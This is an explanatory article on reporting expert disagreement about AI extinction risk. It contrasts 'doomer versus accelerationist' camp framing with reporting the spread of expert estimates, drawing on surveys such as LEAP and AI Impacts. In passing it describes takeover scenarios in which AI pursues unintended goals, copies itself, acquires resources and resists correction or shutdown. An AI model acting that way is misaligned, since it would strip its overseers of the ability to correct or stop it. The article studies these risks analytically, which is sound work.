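# Reporting views on AI risk: opposing camps or the spread of expert opinion

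## What is the difference between reporting camps and reporting a spread?

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think there is some chance that it will kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's power to decide its own future. They disagree about how large the chance is, and some put it at practically nothing. Journalists have two main ways of describing this disagreement. They can present it as a contest between groups, usually "doomers" on one side and "skeptics", "boosters" or "accelerationists" on the other. Or they can ask a specified group of experts one question and report how the answers are spread across the group. The two formats can give readers quite different impressions of the same experts.

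### The catastrophe in dispute and p(doom)

In the usual account of the danger, developers build systems that outperform people at nearly every task, the systems have goals their developers did not intend, and nobody can correct them or switch them off. Some writers also include disasters that people cause with AI's help. Extinction is the worst outcome, but many researchers consider it a comparable catastrophe if people survive under the permanent control of machines. Doubters dispute different parts of this account. Some think such powerful systems are far off. Others, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, expect even superintelligent machines to have no built-in desire for self-preservation.

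Harms that AI already causes fall outside this dispute, though critics often bring them into it. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons.

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Someone with a credence of 5 percent thinks the claim is about as likely as drawing the one marked card from a pack of twenty. An insurer can count past house fires, but nobody has a record of past AI takeovers, so a credence about one is only a statement of belief.

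P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among rationalists, an online community whose main forum is LessWrong. It seems to have first appeared there in a comment in 2009. It reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream" after a post by Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

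That sentence has an outcome (everyone dies) and a deadline (ten years). People tend to drop or change both when they repeat the claim. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly, but a few lines later described the claim as a chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030", about six years before the original deadline. Shendruk's main complaint was that a percentage lends scientific authority to a claim with no data behind it.

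The choice of outcome matters at least as much. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), published his probabilities for several outcomes. A headline writer could have called any of these three his p(doom): 22 percent for an AI takeover, 20 percent for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46 percent for humanity having ruined its future beyond repair in the same ten years.

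### The two formats

Camp framing means presenting views on AI risk as a contest between two or a few opposed groups, each with a spokesperson. A recent example is eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an explainer from the news agency AFP, which opens with a debate that "has hardened into warring camps", though it allows for a cautious middle. Euronews published the similarly titled *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) the same day. Later that month, in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue (2026) told public radio's audience that the debate is not a clash between two sides and offered a guide to its factions. A guide to several factions is more detailed than a guide to two, but even a long list of factions does not show how many experts belong to each one or to none.

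Distributional reporting describes how views are spread across a stated group of people, including the middle and the tails (the few answers at either extreme). The report has to name the group because authors at AI conferences, safety staff at AI companies and trained forecasters may answer differently.

In journalism studies, false balance means giving opposing views equal standing when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favors one, as when a broadcaster pairs a climate scientist with someone who denies that the planet is warming. Weight-of-evidence reporting includes the opposing views but also states which one most of the evidence and most experts support. People disagree about whether pairing a doomer with a skeptic counts as false balance.

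### Where the labels come from

"Doomer" is older than the AI debate. By 2008 people were using it on internet forums whose members expected society to collapse when oil ran short. Ten years later users of the message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a cartoon of a man in his twenties who had given up, and people soon applied the word to climate pessimists. In the AI debate, TechTarget reported, people sometimes call themselves doomers but more often use the word as a pejorative for others.

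People who use the word "doomer" don't agree on what it means. The forum post *some reasons to not say doomer* reports that its author took a doomer to be somebody with a p(doom) above about 80 percent, then asked a few people at a party and got moderately different definitions. The post's main objection is that the word turns a belief into an identity, which people tend to defend rather than revise when the evidence changes. It suggests "AI pessimist" for anyone who needs a short term.

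The critic Benjamin Noys popularized the term "accelerationist" in 2010 for thinkers who wanted to push the forces of capitalism further instead of resisting them. Its current use in the AI debate comes mostly from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon announced in May 2022 under his Twitter pseudonym, Beff Jezos. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. In a March 2023 Twitter discussion, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon said that effective altruism was popular and that the founders "decided to troll them a bit".

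Unlike doomers, accelerationists chose their own label, and some well-known investors added it to their online profiles. They also gave their opponents a label, "decels". Accelerationists share a view about pace. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) wanted to speed up the growth of civilization and intelligence, and warned that over-regulation slows it down. A person can hold this view without having a low p(doom). According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, both founders have said repeatedly that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, and that they object to using fear as the main guide.

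"Skeptic" is an ordinary English word, not a label that began with a particular post. Reporters use it both for people who doubt that AI will become very powerful and for people who doubt that very powerful AI would kill everyone. It can also suggest that someone is unworried about AI in general when they are not. In the subtitle of *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) dismissed extinction by 2030 as a fantasy but also said that AI already causes harm and carries many real risks.

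So the labels combine at least three questions: how likely a catastrophe is, how capable AI will become, and how fast anyone should build it. Ethan Zuckerman's January 2024 column for Prospect, on Sam Altman's brief removal as head of OpenAI, is one of the clearer statements of the two-camp view, and it shows this confusion. Zuckerman defined doomers as people who believe AI could destroy humanity, and accelerationists as people who believe we owe it to future generations to speed AI up. The first definition is about what might happen and the second is about what to do, so one person can fit both. Zuckerman did not join either side, and closed by asking for more attention to the biases of existing systems. But the Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard institute where he is a faculty associate, reduced the column to a power struggle between doomers and accelerationists.

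Reporting camps also hides disagreement about how capable AI will become. At the Munk Debate on AI in 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued together against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. LeCun treated the dangers as engineering problems that people would solve on the way to very capable machines. Mitchell doubted that AI would come close to the threatening stage in the near term. They were on the same team because the motion was about likelihood, but a debate about how soon human-level AI will arrive might well have split them.

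Even writers who object to the two-camp story sometimes use it. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* calls the choice between salvation and extinction a "false dichotomy" and urges reporters to reject it. It later divides the field into optimists who build AI and doomsayers who want to stop them.

### Ten experts, two stories

Suppose a reporter asks ten experts for the probability that AI will cause human extinction before 2100. The experts and their answers are invented. In percent, from lowest to highest:

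0, 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50, 90

The median is the middle answer. With ten answers it lies halfway between the fifth and the sixth, and as both of those are 5, the median is 5 percent. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number: 183.1 divided by 10, or about 18 percent. The middle half is the range from the 25th percentile to the 75th. A simple way to find it is to take the median of the lower five answers, which is 1, and the median of the upper five, which is 20. (Other conventions move the ends a little when the group is this small.)

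The highest answers pull the mean far above the median. The single answer of 90 makes up almost half the total. Without that answer, the mean would drop to about 10 and the median would still be 5. Only three of the ten experts gave a figure above the mean. A reporter could call either number the view of "the average expert" without lying, which is a good reason to avoid the phrase.

Here is the camp story:

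> Scientists are at war over whether AI will wipe us out. One leading researcher puts the odds at 90 percent, another at one in a thousand.

And the distributional version:

> Ten experts estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction before 2100. Their median answer was 5 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 20 percent. One expert said zero, and two said 50 percent or more.

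Both figures in the camp story are correct, but it omits the other eight people, six of whom answered between 1 and 20 percent. A reader who averages the two figures gets 45 percent, higher than eight of the ten answers. The story also includes no deadline.

The bigger defect is that the same two quotations could come from a very different group. If five experts had said 0.1 percent and the other five 90 percent, there would be two camps with nobody between them, and the camp story would be fair. A reader who has only the quotations cannot tell which group the reporter talked to. A reporter who lays out all the answers will show when they cluster at the two ends. Summary figures are less reliable here, because the median of the divided group is about 45 percent, which none of its members gave.

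The distributional version also has gaps. The largest is that it leaves out why one expert is nearly sure of extinction and another rules it out, and a reader would need those arguments to judge between them. The camp story has room for arguments, if the reporter asks each spokesperson for one. The figures also don't show how fast the ten experts want AI to advance. The median of 5 percent describes the estimates of these ten people, and it would be the true probability of extinction only if the middle of this group happened to be right.

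### Disagreement between people and doubt within one person

"From 1 to 20 percent" describes how the experts' estimates differ from one another. Readers can easily mistake it for the range each expert has in mind, especially when a reporter shortens it to "experts put the risk at 1 to 20 percent".

Uncertainty and disagreement can each occur without the other. Ten experts who all answer 5 percent agree, yet each may feel that the figure is little better than a guess. If five answer 0.1 percent and five answer 90 percent, their disagreement is about as wide as it can get, but every one of them could be confident. "Scientists are unsure" suits the first group, and "scientists disagree" suits the second.

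People are often very unsure of their own figures. Christiano warned that he might say 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, mostly with no new evidence. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, gave his p(doom) in 2023 as a range from 10 to 90 percent. A survey that allowed only one number would have hidden that range from anyone reading the results.

One person's estimate can also reflect disagreement with others. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, gave two figures for his p(doom). His own impression was above 50 percent, but his estimate after considering everything, including the opinions of people who saw less danger, was 10 to 20 percent. A reporter who wants to give a single figure for Hinton has to choose between them.

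## Do AI experts fall into camps?

A reporter who describes two camps of experts is making a factual claim that opinions gather in two places, with few people in between. The study that comes closest to supporting this claim is Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a small survey of 111 AI experts, which concluded that they cluster into two viewpoints. Experts in the first group see AI as a controllable tool, while those in the second see it as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than software.

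### Field's two clusters

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 percent responded. Most of those emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

Field used the language model Claude to search 42 earlier interviews with AI experts for objections to arguments about AI risk, then turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the statements, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last four columns give average ratings.

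| Statement, shortened | Agree | Everyone | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 3.34 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
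| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

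The safety researchers differed from the other respondents, most of all on whether catastrophic risks are overstated and whether people can always turn AIs off. But they made up only 9.3 percent of the sample. The published percentages for each job are consistent with a sample of 86 people, which would include eight safety researchers. Their average ratings on the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, as they would be if only seven of them had rated the statements. Academics and industry staff made up most of the sample, and their average ratings were within half a point of each other on every statement.

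Two of the answers are hard to fit into camps. While 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. These shares add up to 120 percent, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. Someone can reasonably think the warnings are exaggerated and still want researchers to worry, but that view doesn't fit a division into doomers and skeptics.

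Field identified the two viewpoints by checking which answers went together. People who thought the risks were overstated tended to think that AIs would be tools without goals and that we could turn them off. People who expected self-preservation drives to emerge tended to think researchers should be concerned. Field drew a diagram of these links, joining two statements if the correlation between them was at least 0.25, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other.

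The clusters on that diagram are clusters of statements. Finding clusters of people is a different job.

### Why linked answers don't prove two humps

We should expect linked answers from people spread along a single scale, even if they don't form camps. Suppose nine researchers differ only in how worried they are, from 1 to 5. One is at 1, two are at 2, three are at 3, two are at 4 and one is at 5, so a graph of their worry has one hump, in the middle. Each researcher rates the statements "risks are overstated" and "we can always turn AIs off" at 6 minus their level of worry. The two ratings have a correlation of 1, the highest possible, yet the most common position is the middle one.

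Averages can't settle the question either. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, Field reported a mean of 3.13, a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.19, and 43 percent agreeing. Both of these invented groups of 100 people would produce all three figures:

| Answer | Group with one hump | Group with two humps |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 13 | 5 |
| Disagree | 15 | 35 |
| Neutral | 29 | 17 |
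| Agree | 32 | 28 |
| Strongly agree | 11 | 15 |

A researcher needs each person's answers to tell which group is closer to the real one. The simplest approach is to average each respondent's ratings of the linked statements, after reversing the ratings of statements that express the opposite view, and plot how many people got each score. Two camps would appear as two peaks with a dip between them.

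Small samples often have dips by chance, so the researcher also needs a statistical test, commonly Hartigan's dip test. It finds the one-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest gap between the two. It then estimates how often a sample from a one-peaked population would have a gap that large. If that would almost never happen, the researcher can reject the idea of a single peak. With about 100 respondents, the test would probably detect only a deep dip.

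How a survey recruits respondents can also affect whether experts appear to fall into camps. If a researcher adds safety specialists from one fellowship to a list of conference authors, the responses may show a second peak that would not exist in a random sample of the field.

### Sorting people into profiles

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard did look for groups of people. In a 2025 article in the *Journal of Risk Research*, they sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw the risks and benefits of AI, and compared them with members of the public. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, give the resulting shares:

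| Profile | View of AI | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High risks and high benefits | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | Middling risks and benefits | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | High benefits, low risks | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Skeptical | High risks, low benefits | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | Low risks and low benefits | 0.2% | 3.1% |

("Skeptical" here means skeptical of AI's benefits, almost the reverse of its meaning in the dispute over catastrophe.)

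The method, latent profile analysis, assumes that the population is a mixture of hidden groups, each with its own typical ratings. A computer fits a model with one group, then two, then three, and so on, each time searching for the group sizes and typical ratings that make the actual answers most probable. Extra groups nearly always improve the fit, so the analyst penalizes complexity and usually prefers the model with the best penalized score, provided that its groups make sense. The model also estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group.

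The data evidently came from a survey described earlier in Bao's doctoral dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which has the same number of respondents and the same 8 percent response rate. In March and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Bao contacted US-based scientists who had published AI papers. They rated how likely AI was to bring about five benefits, including a stronger economy and better health, and five risks, including worse inequality and lost jobs. The risks did not include extinction or a loss of human control, so the profiles don't directly measure p(doom), which could be zero or 50 percent for an ambivalent scientist.

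The scientists in Bao's analysis don't appear to fall along a single line from doomers to boosters. If they did, those who saw more risk in AI would see less benefit, but the benefit ratings accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in the risk ratings. The largest group saw plenty of both risk and benefit.

Replacing two camps with five would be a mistake, though, because the same survey gave quite different groups when the analysts treated the data differently. In the dissertation, Bao used a closely related method, latent class analysis, after collapsing the seven-point ratings into three levels. This also produced five groups, and the ambivalent group was again 41 percent of the scientists. But 21 percent were skeptical, more than twice the share in the later analysis, and only 9 percent were ambiguous.

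Part of the reason is that these methods can divide a smooth spread of opinion into several profiles. Two bell-shaped groups of equal size and spread form a single hump when combined, unless their centers are more than two standard deviations apart. A two-group model may fit such data best even though a graph of the answers has no dip.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

Field suggested that some experts are unconcerned because they don't know the safety literature. Among respondents who were familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, which would produce the same pattern.

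*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project that put a related idea to a much harder test. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and improve predictions, recruited 22 people for eight weeks.

The organizers chose these people because they disagreed. In an earlier forecasting tournament, each of the eleven "skeptics" had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. Nine were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and two were experts in relevant fields. The organizers expected each of the other eleven, the "concerned" group, to put the chance above 10 percent. They found this group through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the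 project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

At the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent in the concerned group and 0.12 percent among the skeptics. The researchers selected the two groups for being far apart, so the gap between them can't show that experts in general are far apart. Quoting the two figures as the two sides of expert opinion would therefore be misleading.

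Even here, the two groups' final answers nearly met, with the skeptics' ranging from 0.0001 to 2 percent and the concerned group's from 2.4 to 55 percent. The highest answer among the skeptics was less than half a percentage point below the lowest in the concerned group, whose own answers spanned more than 50 points.

The question also defined existential catastrophe strictly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32 percent and 1 percent. The ratio between these medians is smaller than for existential catastrophe, but the disagreement is still large.

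Discussion changed the participants' estimates very little. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views, which they did well. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk, which had grown after GPT-4's release. So ignorance of the arguments can't be the main reason these skeptics were unworried, although it may still matter for experts who have never spent a week on the subject.

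The two groups mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88. They disagreed about what would happen next:

- **Timing.** The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The skeptics' was 2450.
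- **Goals.** They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
- **Difficulty.** They had different views on whether killing every last person would remain hard for an advanced AI.
- **Response.** They also differed over how well society would deal with the danger.

These disagreements reflected different starting points. The skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior demonstrated.

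Waiting for the demonstrations might narrow the gap, though the expected effect seems small. The participants looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues paired each skeptic with each concerned participant and calculated how much learning the answer would be expected to narrow their disagreement. For the median pair, the gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. That figure averages both possible answers, weighted by how likely the participants thought each was, and a surprising answer could move people much further.

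The two groups disagreed much less about the longer term. Forecasting Research Institute researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The median estimate of the probability was 40 percent in the concerned group and 30 percent among the skeptics. Participants had been recruited to form two camps, but a reporter who asked only about the next thousand years would have had a hard time finding them.

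The label "skeptic" was also a poor guide to what people wanted done about AI risk. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying warranted the same policy response as a 25 percent chance.

### Disagreements that don't line up

LeCun and Mitchell argued the same side of the Munk Debate for different reasons. LeCun trusted engineers to make very capable machines safe, while Mitchell doubted that such machines were near. Their opponents, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, held a third position, that AI could become extremely capable and that people might fail to control it.

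On this three-sided account, LeCun agreed with his opponents about capability and with his teammate, Mitchell, about the threat. Different evidence therefore bears on LeCun's and Mitchell's positions. Rapid progress in AI counts against Mitchell's doubt but has little bearing on LeCun's confidence. A well-designed AI system that resisted every attempt to correct it would count against LeCun's confidence. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration mostly expected powerful AI this century, so they were closer to LeCun than to Mitchell on capability. A reporter who quotes either LeCun or Mitchell as "the skeptic" doesn't tell readers what that person doubts.

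In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, Thorburn (2023) argues more broadly against dividing people into two camps. The essay covers a different pair of camps, people worried about harms that AI already causes and people worried about losing control of future AI. Thorburn calls these two stereotypes "Ethics" and "Alignment". The dispute between them intensified in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

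Thorburn accepts that the groups differ, probably mainly in how likely they think AI is to get out of control, but also in their academic cultures, manners and jargon. But the essay lists seven questions on which people disagree, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether recent advances are a real step change, and whether talk of extinction benefits AI companies. Seven yes-or-no questions allow 128 combinations of answers, and two camps account for only two of them. Answers may well correlate, as Thorburn says, but that doesn't mean everyone holds one of those two sets.

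The essay also warns that describing opposing camps can help create them. If people sort themselves into sides, fewer of them hold a mixture of views, and there are fewer "surprising validators", people who can make one group's concerns credible to the other. The claim is plausible, and Thorburn supports it with research on political conflict, but gives no measurements showing that coverage of AI has had this effect.

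In one large survey, some answers cut across the usual labels of "doomer" and "accelerationist." O'Donovan and colleagues analyzed responses from 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, and 51 percent thought that AGI was inevitable. These researchers were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5 percent against 1 percent), and also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. If opinion ran along a single line from doomer to accelerationist, we would expect a group with more of that worry to have less desire for speed. These are comparisons between groups, though, so the researchers who had the worry need not be the ones who wanted speed.

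Events in 2026 made the labels even harder to apply. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call.

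These people are building the systems in question, and most are competing to build the strongest one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block risky training and proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but opposed a general pause. Neither "doomer", which fits the warning, nor "accelerationist", which fits Amodei's work building AI, describes this proposal. People who want all frontier development to stop would reject it as too weak.

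The opposition doesn't fit the labels neatly either. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Someone could make that objection whether their p(doom) was zero or 50 percent.

### The best case for talking about camps

Still, the camps have some basis in fact, because some of the beliefs do go together. Field's correlations were often modest, but they were in the directions one would expect from the two viewpoints, and the adversarial collaboration found differences in outlook that barely narrowed over weeks of conversation. A reader who knows that someone expects AI to become an agent with its own drives can guess that person's other views better than chance.

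Evidence also suggests that people's social groups influence their views on AI risk. For both groups in the adversarial collaboration, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take such a change as a sign of important new information, though they allow that people may just defer to their friends. Either way, a reporter who treats each expert's estimate as independent will miss the influence of peers.

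Organization and money are easier to observe than beliefs. Effective accelerationists named themselves, so a reporter can accurately call them that. Thorburn records the complaint that people worried about uncontrollable AI are better organized than those worried about present harms, and better at recruiting students and getting sympathizers into influential positions. Some in the first group dispute that they have more resources. A chart of experts' probability estimates would leave out this argument, including who pays for the research and who advises ministers.

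Political contests often have two sides, whatever voters and lobbyists privately believe. Legislators vote for or against a bill. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, both the AI industry and supporters of stricter safety rules had campaign groups. Transformer (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that the industry's groups did badly and the pro-safety groups did well. An account of that contest would be worse if it left out the sides.

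In such a story, the reporter needs to name the organizations in the coalition, their funders and the measure they support. People can join the same coalition for different reasons. A safety researcher with a p(doom) of 30 percent and a superforecaster who puts the risk at 1 percent but considers that intolerably high could both support mandatory testing of new models. A headline calling them both doomers would mislabel the superforecaster.

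## How widely do experts differ on the probability of catastrophe?

The best current figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly over three years. In Wave 9 of the survey, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

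In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the institute later gave the experts' figures without tying them to a scenario.

| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
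| No scenario attached | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The top and bottom rows are conditional probabilities, so a headline such as "Experts put the risk at 10 percent" leaves out the condition. A person's overall probability is the average of their conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. Suppose a panelist gives slow progress a 40 percent chance, rapid progress 20 percent, and something in between 40 percent, and puts the risk in those cases at 2, 10 and 5 percent, respectively. The overall risk is then (0.4 × 2) + (0.2 × 10) + (0.4 × 5), or 4.8 percent. Group medians need not follow this rule exactly, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person, but the panel's 5 percent is about what we would expect.

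It is less clear how likely the experts think rapid progress is. In an early wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. The average expert said 23 percent, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. That figure is a forecast of how the panel will vote, so it shouldn't be used as the probability of rapid progress in the calculation above.

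The bottom row may deserve more weight than the panel apparently gave it. In Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that would take a human expert 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on May 8 the evaluation group METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. But software tasks are only a small part of the rapid scenario, which also requires machines that do physical work as well as the best humans.

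In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about how severe a disaster would become. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to adopt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause, then divided each expert's figure for AI by their total. The median expert attributed 67 percent of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30 percent if it is slow. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every other path to disaster, while those who gave it a small share thought the other paths were dangerous enough without it.

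### People who work on the problem

People who work on these risks professionally give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering run by the Centre for Effective Altruism for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to let the organizers publish their answers. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent.

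The question didn't mention AI. Most attendees presumably had AI mainly in mind, but one wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Attendees also defined disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought this might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind remained. So two attendees who expected the same future could have given very different numbers.

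Part of the gap between this group and LEAP may come from when each expects AGI. The summit's median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. LEAP's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The definitions differ, but the summit's was not obviously easier to meet. It required AI able to take over more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones. LEAP's excluded physical work but required AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional at an affordable cost.

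Timing can't explain much of it, though. Among the summit's attendees, people who expected AGI sooner did tend to see more risk, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25. And when LEAP's experts assumed AI as good as the best humans by 2030, three years before the summit's median date, their median was still 10 percent. (Some of the remaining difference is in the outcome, because people can lose control of their future permanently without a tenth of them dying.)

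### Authors at AI conferences

The largest set of probabilities dates from October 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. A journal published the results in October 2025, so they can look two years newer than they are. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes four versions of the question about catastrophe.

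Nearly everyone got the first version, which set no deadline. The researchers asked participants to assume that somebody will build machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent.

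Each participant then got one of three further questions, assigned at random:

- **AI in general.** How likely are advances in AI to cause human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species? The median was 5 percent, and 47 percent of people answered 10 percent or more.
- **Loss of control.** How likely is the same outcome because humans can't control advanced AI? The median was 10 percent, and 51 percent answered 10 or more.
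- **With a deadline.** This was the first of these questions again, limited to the next 100 years. The median was 5 percent, and 41 percent answered 10 or more.

Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet it got the higher median. The underlying answers differed only slightly. The share answering 10 percent or more was 47 percent on the general question and 51 percent on the one about loss of control. Because a great many people choose round numbers like 5 or 10, that small difference was enough to double the median. With samples of 1,321 and 661 people, a four-point difference could plausibly be chance. A reporter who has that share as well as the median is much less likely to report the difference as news.

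AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from one survey to the next so that it can track changes, according to its *FAQ*. The median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the last two surveys, the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents answering 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. Over the same period, the forecast date for a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. So researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner without becoming more afraid of it, which is another reason to doubt that timing drives the differences in risk estimates.

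Even the steady 5 percent depends on who runs the survey and who replies. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by another team, which questioned authors from two of the same conferences and offered the same five outcomes, but its median for "extremely bad" was 2 percent.

### The 2022 tournament

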